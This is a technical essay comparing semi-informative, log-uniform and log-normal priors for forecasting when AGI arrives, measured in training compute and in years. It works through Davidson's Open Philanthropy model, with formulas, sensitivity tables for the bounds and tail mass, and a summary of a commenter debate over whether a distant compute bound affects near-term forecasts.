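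If a trial is a single FLOP, a factor of 81 is far too narrow. A forecaster who is 90% confident of success by 10^40 FLOP would have a median of about 10^39 FLOP, and would put the chance of success below 10^24 FLOP at about one in a thousand trillion. Davidson defined trials as percentage increases because of this concentration of probability.

When a trial is a fixed percentage increase or an order of magnitude, the factor of 81 applies to the number of *orders of magnitude* above the start. In the 90% example, the middle 80% of the probability runs from a quarter of an order above the start to twenty orders above it. The requirement has a 40% chance of falling between 0.25 and 2.2 orders, and the same chance of falling between 2.2 and twenty. The forecaster had already taken a logarithm to express uncertainty about the scale of the requirement, and applying the formula in effect takes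 a second one.

The calendar-year version has this problem too. Raising the confidence in success by year 1,000 to 99% lifts the first-year chance to 9% and the chance for the sixteen years after 64 failures to 18%. The 64 failures limit the second increase, since m/(b + n + m) can't exceed 16/80, or 20%, however small b becomes. The limit is much looser after only one or two failures.

### What the long tail is good for

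Without an end-point, the long tail is the main reason to use this family of priors. With a first-trial probability of 1/300 and one virtual success, the chance that AGI takes more than 10,000 years of effort is 2.9%. After 10,000 years without success, the annual chance of success would have fallen to about 1 in 10,300.

Davidson compares this with a *geometric distribution*, under which the annual chance stays at 1/300 forever, so 10,000 years of failure has a probability of about 3 in a thousand trillion. This distribution is the limit of his family as the number of virtual successes goes to infinity. He rejects it because no amount of failure changes its estimate.

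Davidson also rejects a normal distribution over years, under which the annual chance of success rises over time. With a mean of 100 years and a standard deviation of 50, the chance of success in the next year is about 1.6% if AGI hasn't arrived by year 100, and about 15% if it hasn't arrived by year 500. Davidson credits Fallenstein and Mennen with noticing this behaviour. They proposed a *Pareto distribution* for the arrival of AGI, which has a long tail and depends only on proportions, so the chance of success in the next year after one year of failure is the same as in the next thirty years after thirty years of failure.

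Davidson accepts that rule for the distant future but not for the beginning. After one year of work on a hard problem, nobody should think that a second year has the same chance of success as the whole period from year 30 to year 60, because people knew the problem was hard before they started. His central prior gives a 0.3% chance of success in year two and an 8.4% chance in those thirty years. After 10,000 years without success, the record of failure matters far more than the original estimate, and the chance for the next 10,000 years is 49%, close to the 50% from a Pareto distribution with one virtual success.

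How much probability to put in the tail is a matter of judgment. The Open Philanthropy report tabulates the chances that AGI takes longer than various periods, but its figures for one virtual success are ten times too small from 150,000 years onwards. For instance, it gives a 0.02% chance of needing more than 150,000 years, which should be 0.2%. Half a virtual success gives a much heavier tail, with a 12% chance that AGI takes more than 10,000 years and a 3% chance that it takes more than 150,000.

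Defining a trial as a percentage increase in research effort makes the tail even heavier. Davidson considers a case where each trial is a 1% increase in total research effort and the number of researchers grows by 4.3% a year until 2100, then stays constant. The prior gives a 41% chance that AGI takes more than 1.2 million years. So much probability falls this late because the prior treats each doubling of effort alike, and once the number of researchers stops growing, each doubling takes about twice as long as the one before.

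### Is research a series of trials?

Some critics think the trial model is too unrealistic to be informative. If every trial has the same chance of success, a failed trial leaves researchers no closer to the goal, whereas in practice each generation builds on the last. The chance of inventing a practical electric light bulb, for example, was zero for a very long time and then rose steeply. Inventors in ancient Greece could not have made any electric bulb, even if thousands of them had worked on it for centuries. By the early nineteenth century, inventors could make expensive lamps that soon burned out, and by Thomas Edison's time a practical bulb was close.

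Edison's own work looks more like a series of trials. He tested thousands of plant materials as filaments, and he might have found a good one sooner or later than he did. But his short search came at the end of a long history, after other people had solved most of the earlier problems. A constant chance of success may describe those few years of searching fairly well, but it is a poor description of the whole history from the first attempt to the finished product.

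Davidson agrees that the assumption is unrealistic. He discusses it in his report and at greater length in his reply to a review by Alan Hajek and Jeremy Strasser. He suggests, among other things, starting the count later, so that the prior ignores years when success was impossible. He admits that this only partly helps, because the real chance would rise gradually instead of jumping from zero.

He also tries a model in which AGI requires several separate achievements, each with its own semi-informative prior. With ten achievements, he gives each a first-trial probability of 1/17 per year, which keeps the chance of AGI within 100 years at roughly 25%. The chance of finishing all ten in the first decade is then (10/26)^10, or about 0.007%, compared with 3.2% in the single-achievement model. After 64 years without AGI, though, the two models give similar chances for the next sixteen years,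 6.1% and 4.2%. The ten-achievement model leaves open how many achievements remain, so after several decades there might be only one or two.

That makes the trial model more believable for calendar years, but it does little to fix the problem with end-points. Suppose AGI requires ten such achievements, each order of magnitude of compute is a trial for all of them, and the forecaster is 90% confident of having all ten by 10^40 FLOP. The chance of success in the first order of magnitude falls from 31% to 15%, but the median rises only from 10^22.2 to about 10^23 FLOP. The prior for each achievement still has a long tail, so each achievement has to be very likely early on for all ten to be likely by the end.

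Davidson's most general reply is that a forecaster can divide the input into chunks and assign each chunk a probability directly, without assuming repeated trials. The semi-informative prior is then just one possible curve. This answers the objection that the model misdescribes research, but it also gives up the original reason for choosing the curve. Davidson accepts that, on this view, the choice of family is "unmotivated". It can be defended only by showing that its probabilities are reasonable.

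"Semi-informative priors over AI timelines" argues that other reasonable curves would change its estimate for 2036 by less than a factor of two. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, its prior gives 4.2%, a geometric distribution gives 5.2%, and a constant unconditional probability for every year gives 5.3%. But this comparison fixes the chance at the start and looks only a few decades ahead. With an end-point, the forecaster fixes the chance at the far end instead, and the curves can differ much more near the start. If 10% of the probability lies beyond twenty orders of magnitude, the semi-informative prior puts 57% in the first three and an even spread puts 13.5% there, a difference of more than a factor of four.

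## Setting up a log-uniform prior between the two points

The log-uniform distribution is the simplest prior under which the conditional chance of success rises. It needs only a start-point, an end-point and a tail mass. In the running example, a 20% tail mass leaves 80% to divide equally among twenty orders of magnitude, or 4% each.

### The formulas

Let A be the start-point, B the end-point, L the number of orders of magnitude between them, and q the tail mass. The probability density at a requirement of x FLOP is

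f(x) = (1 − q) / (x ln(B/A)), for x between A and B.

Because the density has x in the denominator, each order of magnitude gets the same probability. The band from 10^30 to 10^31 FLOP is ten times as wide as the band from 10^29 to 10^30, but its average probability density is a tenth as high.

Orders of magnitude are easier to work with. The chance that the requirement lies within u orders of the start-point is

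(1 − q)u / L.

With a 20% tail mass, the log-uniform prior reaches a cumulative probability of 12% at 10^24 FLOP, 40% at 10^31 and 50% at 10^33.5. The semi-informative prior with the same bounds and tail mass reaches 50% at 10^26.

If the first u orders have failed, the forecaster strikes them out and divides by what remains, as with the row of boxes. The chance of success in the next m orders is then

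(1 − q)m / (L − (1 − q)u),

as long as those m orders end at or before the end-point. Setting m to 1 gives the conditional chance for the next order, (1 − q)/(L − (1 − q)u).

With no tail mass, that chance is 1/(L − u), where L − u is the distance left to the end-point, so it does not depend on the start-point. Once developers have reached 10^21 FLOP and failed, a prior that starts at 10^15 FLOP and one that starts at 10^21 give the same probabilities for everything above 10^21.

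A tail mass is equivalent to a longer range. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by 1 − q gives

m / (L/(1 − q) − u),

and with L at 20 and q at 20%, L/(1 − q) is 25. A forecaster who is 80% confident of success by 10^41 FLOP therefore has the same chances at every level below 10^41 as one who is certain of success by 10^46.

| Level reached without success | Next order, no tail mass | Next order, 10% tail mass | Next order, 20% tail mass | Share of probability now in the tail, if it began at 20% |
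|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 FLOP | 5% | 4.5% | 4% | 20% |
| 10^26 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 5% | 25% |
| 10^31 | 10% | 8.2% | 6.7% | 33% |
| 10^36 | 20% | 14% | 10% | 50% |
| 10^40 | 100% | 31% | 17% | 83% |

If every attempt up to 10^40 FLOP fails, a forecaster who began with a 20% tail mass should think the end-point was probably wrong.

### A forecast to 2036

Davidson applies this prior to the years from 2020 to 2036 and shows his calculation in a footnote. He starts with 5% for each of the twenty orders of magnitude and reduces it to 4% to allow for a 20% tail mass. The largest training run when he wrote, for OpenAI's language model GPT-3, had already covered 2.7 orders. Spreading their probability over the remaining possibilities raises each remaining order to about 4.5%, which matches the formula's 1/(25 − 2.7) = 4.48%.

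He then estimates how many more orders of magnitude developers will cover by 2036. GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train, and he expects the price of computation to fall by two orders of magnitude by then. If the largest training run then costs $100 million, increased spending adds 1.3 orders, for a total of 3.3. If it costs $100 billion, increased spending adds 4.3, for a total of 6.3. The chance of AGI is 3.3 × 4.5% = 15% in the conservative case and 6.3 × 4.5% = 28% in the aggressive one.

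The main text of the Open Philanthropy report gives 29% rather than 28% for the aggressive case, probably because of rounding. Another footnote puts GPT-3 at about 300 times the start-point, which is 2.5 orders of magnitude rather than 2.7. Using 2.5 would still give 15% and 28%.

Multiplying by a constant 4.5% is correct because that is each order of magnitude's probability as judged in 2020, before anyone knows whether the orders below it will fail. The conditional chance rises as orders fail. If the next 3.3 orders failed, the chance for the order after them would be 1/(25 − 6), or 5.3%.

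Davidson averages the conservative and aggressive cases to get 22%, and gives this model a quarter of the weight in his 15% estimate for computation. He does not use the model in his overall estimate of 8%, for which the only inputs he lists are semi-informative priors and a 10% chance that AGI is impossible.

### Comparing the two shapes fairly

The log-uniform prior gives higher probabilities than the other compute models in the Open Philanthropy report. The closest is the "evolutionary anchor", a semi-informative prior with the same start-point, which gives 13% and 22% compared with the log-uniform prior's 15% and 29%. This might suggest that spreading the probability evenly is the more aggressive choice.

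But the two models also differ in how much probability they put below the end-point. The evolutionary anchor puts 50% below 10^41 FLOP, while the log-uniform model puts 80% there. The results are different when only one assumption changes at a time. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for a further 3.3 orders of magnitude of compute and the second is for a further 6.3, both starting 2.7 orders of magnitude above 10^21 FLOP.

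| Confidence in success by 10^41 FLOP | Semi-informative prior | Log-uniform prior |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13%, 22% | 9%, 17% |
| 80% | 30%, 45% | 15%, 28% |
| 90% | 40%, 56% | 17%, 32% |
| 95% | 47%, 63% | 18%, 34% |

The semi-informative figures use the formula m/(b + u + m), where b is the median distance from the start-point. At 80% confidence, b is 5, so the conservative figure is 3.3/(5 + 2.7 + 3.3) = 30%. The log-uniform figure at 50% confidence is 3.3/(40 − 2.7) = 9%.

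At any given confidence in the end-point, the even spread lowers the near-term figure, while greater confidence raises it under either prior. Davidson's log-uniform model gives a slightly higher figure than his evolutionary anchor because its greater confidence more than offsets its flatter shape. He correctly attributes the high results of both models to their late start, but this doesn't explain the difference between them because they share the same start-point.

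The table also shows that the log-uniform prior avoids the problem with the semi-informative prior. Raising the confidence in success by 10^41 FLOP from 80% to 95% adds 17 percentage points to the semi-informative prior's conservative case, but only three to the log-uniform's. The log-uniform spreads the added probability over the whole range instead of concentrating it at the low end.

### Moving the bounds

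The result now depends heavily on the end-point, so an error there matters more. The next table changes one input at a time and keeps developers' position in 2020 at 10^23.7 FLOP.

| Change to the log-uniform prior | 3.3 more orders | 6.3 more orders |
|---|---|---|
| None (10^21 to 10^41, 20% tail mass) | 15% | 28% |
| End-point at 10^36 | 21% | 39% |
| End-point at 10^46 | 12% | 22% |
| End-point at 10^60 | 7% | 14% |
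| Start-point at 10^18 | 14% | 27% |
| Start-point at 10^23 | 15% | 29% |
| Tail mass of 10% | 17% | 32% |
| Tail mass of 50% | 9% | 17% |

An end-point that is five orders of magnitude too high or too low changes the conservative figure by only a fifth to two fifths. The estimates of evolution compute that Ahuja and Schmidt discuss run from their own 2 × 10^40 FLOP, which leaves the figure at 15%, to 10^60 FLOP for an atom-by-atom simulation, which roughly halves it. Choosing between these estimates, which differ by more than nineteen orders of magnitude, therefore matters about as much as choosing between a tail mass of 20% and one of 50%.

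The start-point hardly matters. With a tail mass it still has a small influence, because a longer record of failure makes the tail more likely, but moving it by five orders of magnitude changes the result by less than one percentage point in the conservative case. The same move changes the semi-informative prior's result, at 80% confidence, from 22% to 39%. The log-uniform's insensitivity to the start-point is an advantage in the running example, where the start-point is speculative.

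The tail mass deserves more attention than it usually gets, especially from anyone who doubts that computation is the main obstacle. In the comments on Holden Karnofsky's 2021 *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, a commenter called "greghb" argues that AI developers may lack the data and training environments that general intelligence needs. He says internet text happened to suit language models, but nobody knows whether it contains enough to teach a system physics. Another commenter replies that Cotra already allows for this in her 10% chance that no amount of computation would be enough with the ideas of 2020, and that anyone more worried can raise it to 25%. Raising the tail mass to 25% would lower the result in the conservative case by only one point, to 14%.

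That answer covers only a permanent shortage of data. If developers can get the data, but only decades after they can afford the computation, AGI will still arrive below the end-point, and the probability placed beyond the end-point will not account for the delay. The forecaster would have to give the next few orders of magnitude less probability than later ones, which a log-uniform prior does not allow.

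### Why spread the probability evenly?

Two bounds alone don't justify spreading the probability evenly between them, since a distribution that peaked at 10^25 FLOP or at 10^38 would also satisfy them. Several arguments support the even spread, but each is weaker than it first seems.

The physicist Edwin Jaynes argued that someone with no idea of a quantity's scale should hold the same beliefs whatever unit it is measured in. Changing the unit from one FLOP to a thousand FLOP lowers every value by three orders of magnitude. For the distribution to stay the same after any such change, its density must satisfy f(cx) = f(x)/c for every positive factor c. The only solutions have the form k/x, which is the density of the log-uniform distribution. Without bounds, its total probability is infinite, so it needs a start-point and an end-point to be a proper distribution.

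But the argument is much weaker for a forecaster with two bounds, who already has some idea of the scale. Changing the unit shifts the bounds on a logarithmic scale, and a bell curve or triangle drawn between them shifts too, so it gives the same answers in FLOP as in thousands of FLOP.

The argument still rules out some alternatives. Suppose a forecaster spreads the probability evenly over the logarithm of the *exponent*, because they think even the number of zeros is very uncertain. The probability that the requirement falls between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP is then ln(24/21)/ln(41/21), or 20%. If the same forecaster counts in units of 10^20 FLOP, the exponents run from 1 to 21 instead of from 21 to 41, and the probability becomes ln(4)/ln(21), or 46%. A forecast should not depend so heavily on the choice of unit, and the log-uniform prior gives 15% with either one.

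The second argument is based on *entropy*, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. On this view, a forecaster should choose the highest-entropy distribution that fits what they know, because choosing any other would mean assuming something they don't know. When they know only that a quantity lies between two bounds, that distribution is uniform.

Maximum entropy justifies a flat distribution on a given scale, but it cannot justify the choice of scale, which the forecaster has to make first. Applying it to the number of FLOP puts 90% of the probability in the last order of magnitude, whereas applying it to the logarithm of that number gives the log-uniform prior.

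Davidson offers a reason for the scale that doesn't depend on ignorance. He borrows a model of technological progress from economics and writes it as

dA/dt = δ × dC/dt × A^φ,

where A is the level of AI technology, C is the largest amount of computation yet used to develop a system, δ is a constant, and φ describes how existing technology affects further progress. If φ is below one, the solution has A growing roughly as C raised to the power 1/(1 − φ). Each 1% increase in computation then brings the same percentage increase in technology, however large C already is. If φ were exactly one, A would grow exponentially with C, and each fixed *amount* of computation would bring the same percentage increase.

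He thinks φ is below one because the number of researchers grew exponentially through the twentieth century while technology improved at a roughly steady rate. If φ were one, progress should have accelerated. This is decent evidence about research in general, but replacing researchers' work with computation goes beyond that evidence.

Even if the model is right, it supports only the logarithmic scale. It suggests that each order of magnitude brings roughly the same amount of progress, but a semi-informative prior assumes this too. Spreading the probability evenly also requires the end-point and the judgment that no part of the range is special.

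A more practical argument comes from Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician who has written about how to value work on research problems of unknown difficulty. Many such problems could turn out to need ten times the resources already spent on them, or a thousand times. If the uncertainty covers that much ground, it is reasonable to treat each doubling of resources as about equally likely to bring the solution. Suppose people have spent z so far, and there is a probability p that the problem will yield somewhere between z and a larger amount y. A small extra amount of spending then has a chance of success per unit of

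p / (z ln(y/z)).

This is the log-uniform density again, with the current level of spending as the start-point. A funder could use it to compare two problems without a theory of either. If each has a 50% chance of being solved by the time total spending on it reaches 100 times its current level, an extra million dollars is ten times as likely to solve the problem that has received a tenth as much money as the other.

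For that purpose, the approximation only has to hold over a small part of the range, such as the next doubling or the next factor of ten. The running example needs it to hold over a much wider range. Even if the approximation is good between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP, it doesn't follow that 10^39 to 10^41 is just as likely. Still, the near-term figure depends mainly on the total probability assigned to the higher orders of magnitude, and hardly at all on how evenly that probability is spread among them.

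Davidson himself is suspicious of arguments like the first two. His work on AGI made him less willing to trust priors based on simplicity, symmetry or maximum entropy. His main example of such a prior is Laplace's rule, which also starts from a flat distribution. He would rather base a prior on the record of similar cases.

His warning applies to the log-uniform he recommends. The evidence from evolution and the brain supports the bounds, but he cites no record of past technologies showing that requirements fall evenly between such bounds. He suggests, as further research, testing his framework on the technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important. A similar test could check the log-uniform. It would need cases where people could have named both a level that was too low and a level that was almost surely enough, and would measure how far along that range each requirement fell.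 If most fell in the bottom third, the log-uniform would understate the chance of a technology arriving soon.

### The edges

A log-uniform distribution changes abruptly at both ends. In the running example, it assigns no probability to the order of magnitude just below 10^21 FLOP and 4% to the one just above, although the argument from the brain is not precise enough to justify such a jump. The jump matters little once developers have passed the start-point, because their failure rules out the levels on both sides of it.

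The upper edge is harder to handle because the formulas fix the total probability beyond 10^41 FLOP but not how it is distributed. If most of it lies far above 10^41, the order of magnitude just above the end-point gets much less probability than the one just below. For AGI dates, the Open Philanthropy report treats it as unreasonable to make one decade ten times as likely as the next without specific evidence. A sharp drop in probability at a soft end-point breaks the same rule for computation.

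The forecaster can smooth the edge by letting the probability decline gradually beyond it. Suppose the tail mass is 20%, and half of it represents the chance that no amount of computation is enough. The other 10% could start at 4% per order of magnitude and decline exponentially, so that the average distance beyond the end-point is 2.5 orders. Continuing at a constant 4% per order would instead use up the whole 20% in five orders and only move the edge to 10^46 FLOP.

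None of this affects the forecast to 2036, because below the end-point the conditional chance depends on the size of the tail mass, not its shape. The details don't need to be settled until developers get close to 10^41 FLOP.

### Does a distant bound say anything about the next step?

Some critics accept the upper bound but deny that it should influence a forecast for the next few years. Two readers argued about this in the comments on *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, using 10^43 operations as the bound and about 10^23 as the current level. One of them, a critic of Cotra's method, asked what would change if a brute-force rerun of evolution took 10^60 operations instead. He suspected that nothing would, and therefore that the bound did not affect the forecast.

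The other reader, who defended the log-uniform, answered that a typical order of magnitude gets about 5% of the probability if the upper bound is twenty orders away, and about 2.5% if it is forty away. He endorsed the general rule that if 10^43 operations are enough and 10^23 are not, then without further information 10^33 has about a 50% chance of being enough. The critic pointed out that by this reasoning, four more orders of magnitude would have a 20% chance of producing AGI. The defender accepted that as a starting estimate for someone who considered nothing else, but said that nobody would rely on it alone.

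The critic's main objection was that programmers often find ways to make a method ten times faster, but a ten-billion-fold speedup almost always comes from a completely different kind of method. In that case, he argued, knowing how much computation the slow method needs doesn't help estimate how much the fast one needs. He also doubted that the bound could constrain neural networks, which might stop improving well before AGI however much computation they received.

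The defender replied that savings as large as ten orders of magnitude are routine for standard computing problems, and that the running time of one method is often a useful guide to the running time of a very different one. For example, sorting ten billion records by comparing every pair takes about 5 × 10^19 comparisons, while a good sorting algorithm needs about 3 × 10^11, which is eight orders of magnitude fewer.

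For other problems, the requirement is near the bottom of the range or near the top, and almost never in between. For example, a lock with twenty ten-digit dials has 10^20 combinations. A thief needs at most 200 attempts if each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, but about 5 × 10^19 on average if the dials don't click. A log-uniform prior would put half of its probability below 10^10 attempts, and most of that half on requirements that fit neither kind of lock.

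The lock example supports the critic, but only because we know how the lock works. A forecaster who doesn't know what kind of problem AGI is has to average over many possibilities, some like the clicking lock, some like the silent one, and some like sorting. This supports the defender, who claimed only that an even spread is a fair summary of that ignorance.

The critic has a stronger case when a forecaster knows more, because that knowledge can change the estimate more than moving the upper bound does. Suppose there is a 50% chance that neural networks will lead to AGI within the next eight orders of magnitude, with each of the eight equally likely, and that otherwise AGI needs a new method whose requirement is equally likely to fall in any of the twenty orders. The chance that four more orders will be enough is then 0.5 × 4/8 + 0.5 × 4/20, or 35%. If the forecaster is instead sure that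 neural networks will fail and that any replacement will need at least 10^30 operations, the chance is zero. Moving the bound from 10^43 to 10^60 would only reduce the original 20% to 4/37, or 11%.

The bound therefore affects the next step, but its effect is modest compared with that of knowing something about the methods in use. The 20% also assumes that the bound is certain. Another participant in the discussion thought that at least 90% of the probability should lie below 10^43. If 10% lies above it, the 20% falls to 18%.

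### Using the prior for years

The log-uniform can also describe the number of years a project will take. With no tail mass, the chance of success in the next m years after t years of failure is

ln((t + m)/t) / ln(T/t),

where T is the end-point.

The chance per order of magnitude still rises, but the chance per year first falls and then rises. As the project ages, each year covers a smaller fraction of an order of magnitude, which lowers the yearly chance, but the distance to the end-point also shrinks, which raises it. For a short interval of length m starting at time t, with the end-point at T, the chance is approximately m/(t ln(T/t)). This is lowest when t = T/e, or about 37% of the end-point.

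| Years of failure, with success certain by year 1,000 | Chance of success in the next year |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1% |
| 50 | 0.66% |
| 100 | 0.43% |
| 368 | 0.27% |
| 500 | 0.29% |
| 900 | 1.1% |
| 990 | 10% |

Davidson considers it common sense that success should be less likely in the 501st year of sustained effort, after 500 years of failure, than in the 51st, after 50. This prior meets that condition, giving chances of 0.29% and 0.66% respectively. It would not meet it if the end-point were only slightly above 500 years, but then the forecaster would have strong grounds for expecting success soon. Placing some probability beyond the end-point delays the rise in the yearly chance of success. If the range starts at year 10 and 10% of the probability lies beyond year 1,000, the yearly chance keeps falling until about year 610.

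The same inputs give a forecast for AGI. After 64 years of failure, the chance of success in the next sixteen is

0.9 × ln(80/64) / (ln(1,000/10) − 0.9 × ln(64/10)) = 0.201/2.935 = 6.8%.

The semi-informative prior gave 8.4% for these years, also with 90% confidence in success by year 1,000. Raising the confidence to 99% increases the semi-informative figure to 18%, but the log-uniform figure only to 8%. Moving the end-point from 1,000 years to 10,000, at 90% confidence, lowers the log-uniform figure to 3.8%.

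The start-point needs more care in years than in FLOP if the forecaster wants to use the prior from the beginning of a project. A range from year 1 to year 1,000 covers three orders of magnitude, so at 90% confidence it gives a 30% chance of success between the first year and the tenth, which is far too high for an ambitious research project. Starting at year 10 avoids this by ruling out success in the first decade. After 64 years of failure the choice makes little difference. The chance of success in the next sixteen years is 6.3% with a start at year 1 and 6.8% with a start at year 10.

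## Setting up a log-normal prior for the same bounds

A log-normal prior needs a centre and a width, but a start-point and an end-point don't determine where the centre should be.

Davidson did not model a log-normal prior, but the calculation is short. A log-normal prior with the same median and tail mass as the log-uniform prior gives an 11% or 24% chance of AGI by 2036, depending on spending, compared with 15% or 28% under the log-uniform prior.

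### The formulas

Let y be the requirement's order of magnitude, so that y = 31 means 10^31 FLOP. Let m be the median of y, and let s be its standard deviation, which measures the width of the curve. About 68% of the probability lies within one standard deviation of the median, and about 95% within two. The density per order of magnitude is the ordinary bell curve,

f(y) = exp(−(y − m)² / 2s²) / (s√(2π)).

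Dividing this by x ln(10) gives the density per FLOP at a requirement of x FLOP.

The chance that the requirement is below 10^y FLOP is Φ((y − m)/s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, a standard function in any spreadsheet. If every level up to 10^y has failed, the chance of success in the next k orders of magnitude is

[Φ((y + k − m)/s) − Φ((y − m)/s)] / [1 − Φ((y − m)/s)].

The table compares this chance under the log-normal and log-uniform priors for one further order of magnitude. Both priors have a median of 10^33.5 FLOP and a tail mass of 20%, so the log-normal has a standard deviation of 8.9 orders of magnitude.

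| Level reached without success | Next order, log-normal | Next order, log-uniform |
|---|---|---|
| 10^21 FLOP | 2.0% | 4% |
| 10^26 | 4.1% | 5% |
| 10^31 | 7.2% | 6.7% |
| 10^36 | 11% | 10% |
| 10^40 | 14% | 17% |
| 10^41 | 15% | depends on the shape of the tail |
| 10^46 | 19% | depends on the shape of the tail |
| 10^51 | 24% | depends on the shape of the tail |

Under the log-normal prior, the chance that the next order of magnitude of compute will be enough, given that less was not, always rises as compute increases. Above the median, each order of magnitude has less prior probability than the one below it, but the total for all higher requirements falls faster. Between 10^41 and 10^51 FLOP, for example, the prior probability that the requirement lies in the next order of magnitude falls by a factor of five, while the prior probability that it lies anywhere above the current level falls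 by a factor of eight.

The log-normal curve has no edge at the end-point of 10^41, because it has the same formula on both sides. The chance is 14% for the last order of magnitude before 10^41 and 15% for the first one after it.

The steady rise becomes hard to defend well beyond the end-point. Under this prior, someone who had seen every attempt up to 10^51 FLOP fail would give even odds to success within another 2.5 orders of magnitude. It would be more natural to suspect that the argument from evolution was wrong, but the log-normal doesn't allow for that unless the forecaster adds a separate probability that no amount of computation is enough.

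### Rising per order, falling per unit

Whether the conditional chance rises or falls depends on the unit. Statisticians call the chance per small additional unit, given failure so far, the *hazard rate*. The hazard rate of a normal distribution steadily increases, unlike that of a log-normal, according to a University at Buffalo teaching page. Sweet (1990), in *On the hazard rate of the lognormal distribution*, complained that some published plots of the log-normal's rate were wrong or misleading. The log-normal's rate always starts at zero, rises to a maximum and then declines very slowly towards zero.

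These results don't conflict with the table, which counts in orders of magnitude. On that scale the distribution is normal and the chance keeps rising. Per FLOP, the hazard rate peaks where

φ(z)/(1 − Φ(z)) − z = s ln(10),

with φ as the standard bell curve and z as the distance from the median in standard deviations. For a wide distribution, the peak is roughly s² ln(10) orders below the median. With s at 8.9, that is about 183 orders below 10^33.5, or 10^-149 FLOP, so the chance per FLOP falls throughout any range that matters.

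The same distinction affects Davidson's condition that an end-point must justify the tail. He describes the tail as falling "super-exponentially", which is true per order of magnitude but not per FLOP or per researcher-year. *Regular and MHR Distributions*, a set of Brown University course notes, treats a hazard rate that never falls as a sign that a distribution is not heavy-tailed, meaning that its density does not fall off more slowly than an exponential. A normal distribution has such a hazard rate, but a log-normal does not, and its density eventually falls off more slowly than any exponential.

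Davidson's condition is therefore right for a forecast in orders of magnitude of compute, but stricter than it needs to be for a forecast in years. His main objection to the normal distribution is that centuries of failure make success next year ever more likely, and this doesn't happen with a log-normal over years.

### Choosing the centre and the width

A forecaster can get m and s from the two bounds in several ways, and each involves a different assumption.

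A *percentile fit* treats the start-point as the 5th percentile and the end-point as the 95th. The median is halfway between them, at 10^31 FLOP. Since 90% of a normal distribution lies within 1.645 standard deviations of its centre, s is 20/(2 × 1.645), or 6.1 orders. This fit is easy to explain, but it gives a 5% chance to requirements below the start-point, which the forecaster had treated as too little compute. It also fixes the tail mass at 5%, whatever the forecaster thinks about repeating evolution.

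A *spread fit* gives the log-normal the same mean and standard deviation as the log-uniform on the log scale. A flat distribution of width L has a standard deviation of L/√12, which is 5.8 for twenty orders of magnitude. About 4% of the log-normal's probability lies beyond each bound. This fit is sensible if the forecaster thinks the even spread is right apart from its sharp edges. It doesn't work when the log-uniform has a tail mass, because the standard deviation then depends on how far the tail extends.

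A *tail fit* gives the log-normal the same median and tail mass as the log-uniform. With 20% of the probability above 10^41 FLOP, the log-uniform's median is 10^33.5, or 7.5 orders of magnitude below the end-point. The 80th percentile of a normal distribution is 0.84 standard deviations above the median, so s is 7.5/0.84, or 8.9 orders of magnitude.

The forecasts to 2036 start from the largest training run in 2020, which is 2.7 orders of magnitude above the start-point. The tail fit puts 13.6% of the probability below that run's level, which leaves 86.4% above it. Compute grows by a further 3.3 orders in the conservative case and 6.3 in the aggressive one, and the probability below the level reached rises to 23.3% and 34.7% respectively. The chance of AGI is therefore (23.3 − 13.6)/86.4 = 11% in the conservative case and (34.7 − 13.6)/86.4 = 24% in the aggressive one.

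| Fit | Median | Standard deviation | Below 10^21 | Above 10^41 | 3.3 more orders | 6.3 more orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile | 10^31 | 6.1 | 5% | 5% | 16% | 36% |
| Spread | 10^31 | 5.8 | 4% | 4% | 16% | 37% |
| Tail | 10^33.5 | 8.9 | 8% | 20% | 11% | 24% |

Most of the difference between the rows comes from the tail mass and the corresponding median. A log-uniform with a 5% tail mass gives 18% in the conservative case and 34% in the aggressive case, so the percentile fit is slightly below the first figure and slightly above the second. The aggressive case reaches 10^30 FLOP, close to the top of that curve.

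The tail fit is the best of these for the running example because it uses the forecaster's own tail mass. But it takes its median, 10^33.5 FLOP, from the log-uniform's even spread, and no evidence about AGI points to that number in particular. A forecaster who rejects the even spread has little reason to keep its median.

A forecaster could also treat the two bounds differently, for example by making 10^21 the 5th percentile and 10^41 the 80th. The median is then 10^34.2 and the standard deviation is 8.0 orders of magnitude. The results are 10% and 23%, close to those from the tail fit.

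### When a bound is hard

The tail fit leaves an 8% chance that AGI needs less than 10^21 FLOP. If the forecaster is sure that such a small amount is too little, the remedy is to cut the curve off at the start-point and scale up the rest so that it adds to 100%. With a lower bound of a and an upper bound of b, both in orders of magnitude, the chance that the requirement is below y becomes

[Φ((y − m)/s) − Φ((a − m)/s)] / [Φ((b − m)/s) − Φ((a − m)/s)].

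If only the lower bound is hard, the first term of the denominator is 1.

Cutting off the bottom of the curve doesn't change the forecast to 2036 if m and s stay the same, because past failures have already ruled out those levels. But removing the 8% raises the median from 10^33.5 to 10^34.4 FLOP and the tail mass from 20% to 21.7%. To restore the intended values, the forecaster has to set m to 31.9 and s to 9.7. The chances for 2036 are then 13% and 28%, almost the same as the log-uniform's 15% and 28%.

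The probability that the log-normal originally placed below the start-point therefore accounts for roughly half of the gap between the two priors in the conservative case and nearly all of it in the aggressive case. The refitted log-normal still differs most from the log-uniform near the bottom of the range. For an increase from 10^21 to 10^24 FLOP, before any failures above the start-point, the refitted curve gives 9% and the log-uniform gives 12%.

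If the forecaster truncates the spread fit at both bounds, success becomes certain in the last order of magnitude, as it does under a log-uniform prior with no tail mass. The truncated curve still gives less probability to the first few orders of magnitude than the log-uniform does, with an 8% chance of success by 10^24 FLOP instead of 15%.

### How much the centre and width matter

The near-term forecast depends more on the median of the log-normal prior than it did on the bounds of the log-uniform prior. Each row below changes the median or the standard deviation of the tail fit.

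| Median | Standard deviation | Above 10^41 | 3.3 more orders | 6.3 more orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^33.5 | 8.9 | 20% | 11% | 24% |
| 10^33.5 | 5 | 7% | 7% | 22% |
| 10^31 | 11.9 | 20% | 14% | 27% |
| 10^36 | 5.9 | 20% | 5% | 14% |

Narrowing the curve to five orders of magnitude lowers the probability at both ends. The conservative figure falls to 7%, but the tail mass also falls from 20% to 7%, which is too low for someone with serious doubts about the end-point. A forecaster can't choose the median, the width and the tail mass separately, because any two of them determine the third.

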